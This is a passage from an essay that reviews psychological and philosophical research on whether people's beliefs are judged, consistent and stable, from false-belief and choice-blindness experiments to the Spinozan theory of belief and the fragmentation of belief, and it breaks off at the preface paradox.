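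In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, that turned out to contain pencils, then asked them what they had first thought was inside. Many three-year-olds said they had thought all along that it contained pencils. They had easily corrected their belief about the tube but couldn't report that they had believed something false. Most people would still say the children had expected Smarties, which adds to the evidence from toddlers against Davidson.

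### Seeing and imagining

Adults know that what they imagine may not be real, but they can't always tell whether they are seeing something or imagining it. In 1910 the American psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them realized the pictures were real. One participant said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

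Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), one problem was that some researchers tested each person many times, and people change their answers once they know what the test is about. Dijkstra and Fleming avoided this in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) by giving each participant only one trial that counted.

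The study's participants looked at flickering visual noise on a screen, imagined a pattern of tilted stripes, and rated how vivid it was. On the last trial, a real pattern slowly appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. For some people it tilted the same way as the imagined one, and for others it was at right angles to it. The participants then said whether they had seen something real or only imagined it.

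Dijkstra and Fleming compared three theories of how people tell the difference:

- If seeing and imagining are separate experiences, it shouldn't matter which way the real stripes tilt.
- If the brain discounts whatever a person is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should be *less* likely to call the stripes real when they match.
- If the brain adds the two signals together and checks whether the total is strong enough, people should be *more* likely to call matching stripes real. Those who do so should also rate their own imagery as more vivid.

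The results from 272 people fitted the third theory. When the stripes matched what people were imagining, 41% said the stripes were real, compared with 25% when they didn't match. So imagining something made people better at noticing it, the reverse of what Perky found. Among people with matching stripes, those who thought the stripes were real rated their imagery 3.12 for vividness on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined them. Most people still didn't recognise that the stripes were real, whether or not their stripes matched, though the stripes were so faint that many people may not have seen them at all.

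One possible explanation was that people had rated the real stripes by mistake instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and no real pattern. Some still said they had seen one, and they too had reported more vivid imagery than the others (2.8 against 2.29).

The philosopher David Hume similarly thought in the 18th century that vivid appearances strike people as real and faint ones as imaginary. But vividness can't be the only test. *Imagery*, a 2026 review, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without being fooled, and that they can often move a mental image just by deciding to, which they can't do with a real object.

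Adults can make these mistakes and still have the concept of error, since anyone who can answer "Was that real, or did you imagine it?" already distinguishes imagination from reality. But they can't tell from the experience itself that they are wrong. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports that people's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake either. The paper contrasts this with lucid dreaming, in which the dream feels real but the dreamer knows that it isn't. Someone who wrongly reported seeing stripes could be in a similar position once the experimenter told them there were none, and would presumably correct the mistake easily.

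People can confuse memories of what they imagined with memories of what happened. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart reality monitoring, and *The Generative Adversarial Brain* credits Marcia Johnson and her collaborators with championing research on it. In a 1979 experiment, Johnson, Carol Raye and colleagues showed people pictures and also had them imagine those pictures, some more often than others. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more times they thought they had seen it. Johnson and Raye later proposed that people judge whether a remembered event was real by the qualities of the memory. Memories of real events usually contain more detail about sights, sounds and places, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the effort of imagining. This method works most of the time, but people can mistake a richly imagined event for a real one, and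 they may then have nothing to check the memory against.

Imagining things that aren't there lets people plan and make decisions. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) regard the risk of mistaking simulation for reality as a potential downside of this ability. A creature that never imagined anything would not run this risk, but that would hardly make it a better thinker.

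### Sugar from a bottle marked "cyanide"

In 1986 Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff poured sugar from a shop-bought box into two clean bottles. Participants labelled one bottle as sugar and the other as sodium cyanide, and the experimenters stirred some sugar from each into water. People were less willing to drink the water with sugar from the "cyanide" bottle, although they had watched both bottles being filled and had chosen which one got that label.

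The participants knew that the label was only a label, and many would have said that their hesitation was silly. In a 1990 follow-up, Rozin and colleagues labeled the contents "*not* sodium cyanide", and people were still reluctant. The word alone seems to have put them off, even in a true statement that the bottle was harmless.

It is unclear which ability failed here. The participants had the concept of a false label, and they had no false opinion to correct. Yet they responded partly as if the bottle held poison. In 2008, the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for such cases. An alief is an automatic, habitual response that combines a way of representing something with a feeling and an urge to act. Her main example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that juts out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it was safe, but some tremble and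 want to get off. According to Gendler, they alieve something like "Long way down! Get off!" despite that belief.

Gendler distinguishes aliefs from beliefs mainly because beliefs change when the evidence does, and aliefs often don't. More proof that the bottle contains sugar would not make it more appealing. If she is right, the drinker hesitates despite having only correct beliefs. Her view would also explain why denying that the bottle contains cyanide doesn't help, because the word "cyanide" brings poison to mind even when "not" comes before it.

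Mandelbaum argued against this in 2013. To explain why people avoid one bottle and not the other, an alief must represent that particular bottle as dangerous. But then it has content that can be true or false, and it guides behaviour, so it does much of what a belief does. He prefers to say that the drinker has two conflicting beliefs. This explains the hesitation without adding a new type of mental state, but it means attributing to people a belief they would sincerely deny.

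A dispositionalist can describe the same person without either term. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues that sincerely endorsing a claim is not enough, or even nearly enough, for believing it. To fully believe it, a person must also "walk the walk". Someone who agrees that the sugar is harmless but pushes the glass away therefore falls a little short of fully believing it. That seems right for someone who refuses to drink under any circumstances. If the person grimaces but drinks it anyway, it seems more natural to say that they believed it was sugar throughout. Gendler's distinction is most useful in this second case.

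### One's own view and the facts

The experiments with stripes and sugar each involved one particular image or label. People show a more general confusion when they treat their own view of a situation as the situation itself. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called this naive realism in 1996. Naive realists assume that they see the world as it is and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree with them. They conclude that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased.

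Ross and Ward describe an experiment that Elizabeth Newton ran for her doctoral thesis in 1990. Some participants tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table, and others tried to name it. The tappers expected the listeners to get about half the songs right, but the listeners identified only three out of 120. A tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

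People who know something struggle to set it aside when judging what others know, which economists call the curse of knowledge. It affects adults even in a version of the Maxi story. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students about a girl called Vicki, who leaves her violin in one of several boxes before her sister moves it. Students who knew which box it was now in sometimes thought Vicki more likely to look there than students who didn't know, but only if they could think of a reason she might. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the study several times in 2014, they found a much smaller effect. Adults plainly understand that Vicki can be wrong, and their own knowledge shifts their estimates only slightly.

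Hindsight has a similar effect on how people remember their own opinions. Before President Nixon went to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards the students tried to recall their estimates. If they thought an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found that it is real but, on average, fairly modest.

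The students made a milder version of the mistake that the three-year-olds made with the Smarties tube. They took in the new facts correctly and forgot that they had thought otherwise. Adults have the concept of a false belief, but they don't always apply it to themselves, especially without a written record of what they said at the time.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that experts make a related error when they reason about probability. Someone who doesn't know how a coin will land gives heads a probability of 0.5, and may then treat this number as a property of the coin. But a person who knew exactly how the same coin had been thrown could give heads a probability close to 0 or 1. Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own ideas for features of the world, or one's own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. Other theorists hold that some probabilities, especially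 in quantum physics, really do exist in the world, so not every case Jaynes had in mind is clearly a mistake. The cases that are mistakes are examples of the failure that concerned Smith, and they occur among people who are used to questioning their assumptions.

### Is understanding a claim enough to believe it?

These confusions would be less surprising if people initially believed every idea that occurred to them, which is roughly what the philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought. René Descartes held the more familiar view that people can consider an idea before deciding whether to believe it.

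Psychologists have turned this disagreement into two theories of how people come to believe things. According to the Cartesian theory, someone who reads that armadillos like soft cheese first understands the sentence and then accepts it, rejects it or reserves judgment. Accepting and rejecting are two outcomes of one process, so they should be about equally difficult. According to the Spinozan theory, understanding the sentence already involves accepting it, and rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort.

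Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two theories to two libraries. One puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction. The other tags only the fiction, which saves work, but if a new novel reaches the shelves before anyone has read it, the librarian will take it for non-fiction. Once all the tagging is done, both librarians give the same answers, so telling the libraries apart requires interrupting the tagging.

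In their first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements about words that they thought were Hopi, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most statements the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button at once. They later said whether each statement had been true or false. In a second experiment, 20 students saw smiling men and learned whether each was really happy or only pretending. The table shows how often students gave the right answer.

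| | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopi words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruptions made people worse only at remembering what was false, as the Spinozan theory predicts. Guessing didn't seem to explain the result for the words, because when students thought they recognised a statement they had never seen, they called it false more often than true.

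The experiment with faces also tested whether people can prepare themselves. Half the time, the students learned that a smile was fake before they saw it, and this didn't help. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't choose to start from disbelief. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. They were more likely to call a false statement about glarks true if they had read it a few seconds earlier without judging it.

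The effect on memory was large, but the evidence was limited in places. Each student in the Hopi experiment saw only two false statements with an interruption, and could also answer that they had received no information or had never seen the statement. Even after an interruption, they called only 33% of the false statements true, compared with 21% without one, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the experiment with faces, the claim that warnings don't help rests on 18 students, who each saw one interrupted fake smile of each type.

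Remembering a statement as true also isn't quite the same as believing it, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), tested whether false information affects decisions. Participants read about a criminal defendant, knowing which details were false, and recommended a prison sentence. Those who had to do another task while reading recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime sound worse and shorter ones when they made it sound less serious. The false details affected their decisions as beliefs would, at least when people were too busy to reject them.

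### Mandelbaum's case

*Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) argues for a strong version of the Spinozan theory, on which people can't avoid believing any proposition they think of. Mandelbaum compares this to stubbing a toe on a rock and immediately getting angry at it, despite knowing that the rock isn't to blame. He claims only that thinking of a proposition raises people's credence in it enough to affect what they do, not that it makes them certain.

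He draws on an experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fakes. The experimenters told some people they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 7. They then admitted they had made up the scores. People who had received high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those who had received low scores still thought they were worse.

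Daniel Wegner and colleagues repeated the experiment but told people beforehand that the scores were fake. People's opinions of themselves still followed the scores, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to beliefs being hard to shift once people have them. Mandelbaum concludes that people believed the feedback automatically and didn't have the energy to keep rejecting it. Gendler's distinction suggests another explanation. Praise may leave someone feeling competent even if she never believes it, and she may then rely on that feeling when she rates herself.

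Mandelbaum also cites personality questionnaires. People who tend to answer "yes" to everything, whether the question is about being shy or being outgoing, respond faster than other people. In a related study, people answered "yes" more often if they also had to listen for piano notes in music. Both results suggest that agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing.

Several critics object to what Mandelbaum means by "believe". *Biased by our imaginings* argues that we call something a belief to explain why it behaves as it does, and that this explanation is lost if "belief" loses its usual meaning. Mandelbaum can reply that the false details about the defendant did influence the prison sentences. This reply works for information that people go on to use, but it is much less convincing for a sentence about paper dogs that the reader dismisses within a second and never acts on.

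### When people can suspend belief

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out in *Believe It or Not* that the statements about Hopi words convey little when they are false. Learning that a twyrin is *not* a doctor tells a person almost nothing, because it could be anything else. Learning that someone does not own a television, by contrast, suggests what sort of person they are. Perhaps people only find it hard to remember that a statement is false when knowing this tells them almost nothing.

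Researchers showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement that was true or false of that person, and sometimes interrupted with a tone. For statements like "this person drinks tea for breakfast", which are uninformative when false, the interruption had the same effect as in Gilbert's work. For statements like "this person owns a television", which are informative when false, it made no difference to how well people remembered that they were false. The strong Spinozan theory doesn't predict this difference, because it implies that people accept every statement they understand, and they understood both kinds.

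In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues measured how quickly 16 students recognised a word after reading a related statement. For example, someone who believes a statement that a person thinks things turn out for the best should be quick to recognise "optimist". The students were quicker when they knew the statement was true than when they didn't yet know whether it was. If they had automatically believed every statement they read, they should have been equally quick in both cases. Both of Hasson's experiments used small samples, as did Gilbert's.

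Guessing was a bigger problem than Gilbert had thought. Suppose a person remembers the labels of 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, and guesses "true" whenever she can't remember. Her chance of a right answer is d + (1 − d)g, where d is the chance of remembering the label and g is the chance of guessing it correctly. This gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 for true statements and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for false ones. Her memory is equally good for both, but her answers make it seem much worse for falsehoods.

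Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder separated memory from guessing in this way and found that, in most of their experiments, people remembered truth and falsity equally well. In one experiment without distractions, they remembered truth better. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) reports a larger test, with a method of analysis published in advance. Nadarevic and Bell showed 208 people 60 claims about made-up products, each with a green badge for true, a red badge for false, or no badge. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should confuse the green-badged claims with those that had no badge, and remember the red badges better.

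Nadarevic and Bell found no statistically significant difference in how well people remembered the badge for true and false claims. Among people who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering it was 0.62 for true claims and 0.66 for false ones. Among people who saw mostly false claims, it was 0.61 and 0.57. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected a difference of 0.15, so the result counts against the idea that people store only a tag for falsehood. But Nadarevic and Bell didn't interrupt anyone, so they didn't test what happens when a person has no time to reject a claim, which is where the Spinozan theory makes its most distinctive prediction.

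*Illusory implications* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that also give the theory some support. People read statements in passing, for example that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. They were then more inclined to accept that it took place during the world wars, which it didn't. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, probably because it feels familiar, but familiarity can't easily explain this result. People had not seen the second statement before, and reading the first made them less likely to accept things that conflicted with it. They had apparently taken the first statement in and drawn conclusions from it. But nobody had told them that it was false, so they may have trusted what they read.

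Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains during a shell game and report signs of an extra step when people think of something without believing it (*Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*). *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) had more mixed findings. People were especially confident when they mistook false information for true, which would be expected if they had believed it automatically. But keeping track of true and false labels lowered their confidence in general, which fits the Cartesian idea that both labels take effort.

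Griffin Pion, Schwartz and Mandelbaum defend the Spinozan theory in a recent handbook chapter, *Believe What We Think!* As Mandelbaum and Ballarini summarise the theory, people can accept many propositions at once, even ones they aren't paying attention to, but can reject them only one at a time, using working memory. Someone who skims a page of falsehoods would therefore be more likely to believe them than someone who considers them slowly, one by one.

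The evidence supports the claim that people often come to treat a statement as true if they are distracted, have no reason to doubt it, or learn nothing useful from its being false. It doesn't support the stronger claim that people *always* believe what they understand, because Hasson's students could withhold belief with only a few seconds to read each statement. When people do treat a false statement as true in these cases, they are failing to correct an error. The participants knew what "false" means, and without the tone they used that label as easily as "true".

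Even on Mandelbaum's version, the failure is no reason to deny that people have beliefs. If he is right, people have far more beliefs than they would admit, including many that contradict each other.

### Judgment as an aspiration

Smith could probably accept all of this, because he treats judgment as a standard to aspire to and would expect people to fall short when they are rushed, frightened or sure of themselves. Falling short of a standard doesn't discredit it, just as people's frequent dishonesty is no objection to honesty. Many of the adults in these experiments could also have done better. Gilbert's students made fewer mistakes when no tone interrupted them, and a tapper would soon revise her estimate if she had to listen to someone else's tapping.

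This is a good defence of the standard as an ideal, but it makes the standard hard to use as a condition on belief. If people had beliefs only while they were exercising judgment, a woman doing two things at once would lose most of her beliefs until she had finished. Requiring only the ability to exercise judgment would be more reasonable. A man who has never questioned his political opinions could then still believe them, as long as he was capable of questioning them.

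Some people can't yet keep ideas and reality apart, and others have lost the ability. The three-year-old who expects Smarties in the tube can't report her mistake a minute later. A man with advanced dementia may look for his glasses in the drawer where he used to keep them and be unable to understand the suggestion that they are somewhere else. Smith could say that the child is at least learning the standard from adults who will hold her to it. But what she will learn later can't explain why she reaches for the tube now, and the man isn't learning the standard at all. The obvious explanation is that the child thinks there are sweets in the tube and the man thinks his glasses are in the drawer. If that is right, someone can have beliefs without having any judgment in Smith's sense.

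## How consistent and stable are people's beliefs?

A man who looks for his glasses in the wrong drawer seems to believe that they are there. But if he also told his wife that they were on the shelf, and a minute later that he had never worn glasses, it would be hard to say which he believed, because what he did and said would be conflicting evidence. Saying that he believed all three wouldn't help anyone predict what he would do. Similarly, if we said that someone believed a shop was both open and shut, we couldn't predict whether they would walk there or stay at home.

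For this reason, many philosophers think that a believer's beliefs must be reasonably consistent with one another and stable over time. Critics argue that language models fail this condition because their answers can change when someone rewords a question. Beliefs can change in response to new evidence and still count as stable. Answers that change for no good reason are a problem, however, and people often give such answers.

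### Opinions that change between interviews

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions about policies such as foreign aid, job guarantees and federal housing several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews roughly two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. People's loyalty to a political party was much more stable, even though parties supposedly exist to promote policies.

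Perhaps most people had no opinion on the typical question. Suppose a share s had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random, so that half of the rest gave the same answer twice by chance. The total share who gave the same answer twice was 0.65, so s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, which gives s = 0.3. On this model, three people in ten had an opinion.

The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's answers were unstable largely because the questions were vague. In a simple version of his reply, everyone has a fixed opinion, but each answer has probability e of being wrong. People then give the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong. Matching Converse's figure requires (1 − e)² + e² = 0.65, so e is about 0.23. This model fits the figure just as well, with everyone having an opinion.

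If people's answers are unstable because the questions are vague, averaging the answers to several questions on one subject should help, because the errors partly cancel out. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues did this in 2008 and found much more stable opinions. But Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that averaging would also smooth out answers that people had made up on the spot. To separate the two explanations, they looked at whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood.

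One survey asked 475 Americans about four economic policies in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging all four answers instead of using one raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that people's positions relative to each other hadn't changed. The correlation was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on all four policies, and 0.36 among people who didn't know this for any of them. Both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording can't easily explain the gap.

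Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They leave open whether knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable, since people who care about an issue may also take the trouble to learn where the parties stand. Their estimate supports Converse, but it is better evidence about which beliefs people have than about whether they have any. Converse suspected that many people had never thought about the housing question before the interview and wouldn't think about it again until the next one.

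The wording of a question can change people's answers even when its meaning hardly changes. In 1940, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy and others whether it should *forbid* them. Leaving aside those with no opinion, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser still found a clear gap in the 1970s. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later found that people who don't much care tend to say no whichever question they are asked, so the instability again seems to come largely from people without a firm view.

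### Defending a choice one didn't make

Other experiments suggest that people can lose track of a view within minutes. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

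Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two women, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the photograph in their hand, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. The researchers call this choice blindness.

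A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a deep conviction, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page, a hidden slip of paper came away and revealed reversed versions of some statements. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain their answers, including two that now meant the opposite of what they had originally expressed.

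Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. People with extreme views noticed more often, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that an opinion isn't real if its owner doesn't notice its reversal, because that would imply that half the Swedish population had no opinion about the most prominent moral issues of the day.

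More recent work disputes that people are blind to the switches at all. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people in which a computer switched the pictures and a camera measured their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. With colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the switches at the time and identified more afterwards, bringing the total to 92%. With black-and-white faces, the figures were 60% and 72%. Their pupils also widened at switches they hadn't mentioned. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment.

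People may fail to report some switches because they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But unwillingness to speak up can't be the whole explanation, because *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that people still accepted some choices they hadn't made after the experimenters told them to look out for switches.

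The new results weaken the evidence from faces more than the evidence from moral opinions. Hall's participants also had several chances to say afterwards that something had seemed wrong, but they reported only about 4% of the reversals this way. Still, a fluent argument doesn't prove that the reversal fooled someone, because people can defend what they don't believe. In the first pupil experiment, eight of the ten people who never objected said they had noticed the switches, yet had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

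### Linda, and how a zip works

Degrees of belief can conflict too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 people which description they would rather bet on, 56% still chose the second.

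Some of them may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible". In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error rate was 22%, down from 91% with the original question. Most people can evidently follow the rule when the question draws their attention to the numbers.

Tversky and Derek Koehler found another kind of incoherence in 1994. Students estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. If credences had to obey the laws of probability exactly, hardly anyone would have credences. But both groups thought that most deaths were natural, so we can still learn a good deal about what they believed from their answers.

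People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The students then tried to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and lowered their ratings. Two larger groups of undergraduates did the same. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, and they didn't find it for everyday procedures such as cooking.

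In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found a similar drop when people tried to explain political policies, but they couldn't confirm an earlier claim that the exercise makes people's views more moderate. Someone who wrongly thinks she understands zips has a false belief about herself, not a contradictory one, but the illusion may help explain why people keep contradictory beliefs. Someone who has never worked out how a zip closes has little to check a wrong explanation against.

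### Dead and alive

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) found that agreement with one conspiracy theory can correlate with agreement with another that contradicts it. Among 137 British students, the more they agreed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they tended to agree that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (r = 0.25). Among 102 other students, the more they believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid on his compound, the more they tended to believe that he was still alive (r = 0.21).

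Wood and colleagues thought that a general belief in official cover-ups made both bin Laden theories attractive. When they controlled for belief in a cover-up, the link between the two theories disappeared. Other researchers often cited the study as proof that conspiracy theorists believe blatant contradictions, but the philosopher Kurtis Hagen criticised the study in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems* (2018).

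A positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Imagine 100 people who rate two theories from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Eighty accept the official story and give both theories a 1. Ten give the murder theory a 5 and the faked death a 2, and ten do the reverse. Nobody agrees with both theories, but the correlation between the ratings is 0.38 because 80 people reject both.

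In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues tested this explanation in four studies with 7,641 adults. Across all participants, the average correlation between contradictory theories was 0.40. Among people who rejected the official story, it was −0.13, and −0.25 for pairs of theories that required someone to be both dead and alive. People in this group who believed one theory were, if anything, less likely to believe its rival, though a few accepted both. The Diana study was particularly weak evidence of contradictory beliefs, since students' average agreement that she had faked her death was only 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7.

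### One mind, several stores

People sometimes contradict themselves, and the philosopher David Lewis gave his own example in 1982. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true, but not all three. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so if the first two were true, the street and the railway would be at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees apart.

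Lewis's earlier beliefs about the street and the railway had been inconsistent, but each had been definite enough to guide him. He thought he had relied on different fragments of his system of beliefs in different situations and had never used them all at once. When he finally put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

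Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, develop this idea into a theory of memory. In their model, people keep beliefs in separate stores rather than in a single "web of belief" where every change spreads as far as consistency requires. The situation determines which store people draw on. A contradiction within one store triggers a revision, but one between two stores may go unnoticed. Several stores can hold copies of the same belief, so correcting one copy may leave the others in place.

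Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, but the next message corrected this. Over 90% later remembered the correction, yet 90% still mentioned the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, for instance by blaming "burning paint" for the fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people stored the claim and its correction separately, and that questions about causes prompted them to recall the claim.

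Another explanation is that people prefer a discredited cause to having none. When Johnson and Seifert supplied a different cause, people mentioned the paint and gas less often. This shows that people's need for an explanation affects which information they use, though it doesn't rule out separate stores.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a 2008 experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Some guessed again immediately, and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially after three weeks. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added error. They may have drawn on a different store of information the second time, but a single store could produce the same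 result if each guess were a random sample from the values the person considered possible.

Critics doubt that fragments explain anything. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that philosophers' usual talk of fragments doesn't refer to anything psychological. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, saying that someone's beliefs are fragmented merely restates that the person acts inconsistently. If beliefs are stored representations, the inconsistency is explained by people's inability to always access them, and fragments add nothing to that explanation.

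Bendaña and Mandelbaum could accept much of the second point. They see no important difference between two stores and one store that a person can search only half of at a time. The theory is useful if it predicts which situations will bring out which belief. It would explain little if researchers invented a new fragment after every inconsistency.

Fragmentation might even be an advantage. Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and believing* that people whose senses sometimes mislead them may do better if a new belief doesn't immediately affect everything else they think.

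### Neither believing nor disbelieving

Schwitzgebel thinks people can't have contradictory beliefs. His example in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* is a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent and would defend this passionately in a debate. But he is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting, and he needs more evidence to conclude that a woman is clever than that a man is. A representationalist might say that he believes both that the sexes are equally intelligent and that women are less intelligent. On Schwitzgebel's theory he can't believe both, just as nobody can have the full personality of an extravert and of an introvert at once.

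Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, with no yes-or-no answer to whether the man believes in equality. To make sense of the claim that he believes both things, we would have to explain when he acts like an egalitarian and when he acts like a sexist. Schwitzgebel says that once we have explained that, we learn nothing more by adding that he has two contradictory beliefs. The man may still have contradictory representations, but Schwitzgebel doesn't consider a representation a belief.

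Both accounts count inconsistent people as believers, and each fits some cases better. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were definite, and someone who knew which ones he was using could have predicted which way he would turn. Saying that he half believed the street ran east–west would lose that information. But if a person supports federal housing in one interview and opposes it in the next because her answer depends on whatever comes to mind that day, it is more accurate to say that she doesn't quite believe either view than that she has two hidden opinions.

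### Why nobody can check everything

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in 1986 that no creature with limited time and memory could make sure all its beliefs were consistent. Suppose someone has beliefs about n independent yes-or-no questions and about how the answers are connected. The most direct way to check whether these beliefs could all be true is to try combinations of answers until one fits or none are left. Each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so there are up to 2ⁿ to try. Lewis's three beliefs involve only 2³ = 8. The table shows how long larger checks would take a computer that tested a trillion combinations a second.

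| Yes-or-no matters | Combinations | Time to test them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1 second |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 13 days |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 billion years |

Forty billion years is almost three times the age of the universe, and people have beliefs about far more than 100 things. Clever methods can skip many combinations, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Comparing beliefs two at a time would be much quicker, since 100 beliefs make only 4,950 pairs, but it would have missed the inconsistency in Lewis's three beliefs. Someone might be fully consistent by luck, but nobody could make sure of it. It is therefore unreasonable to require full consistency of any believer, human or machine.

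It isn't always clear that a believer *should* be consistent. David Makinson described one such case, the preface paradox, in 1965. A historian has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. But she knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every claim in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

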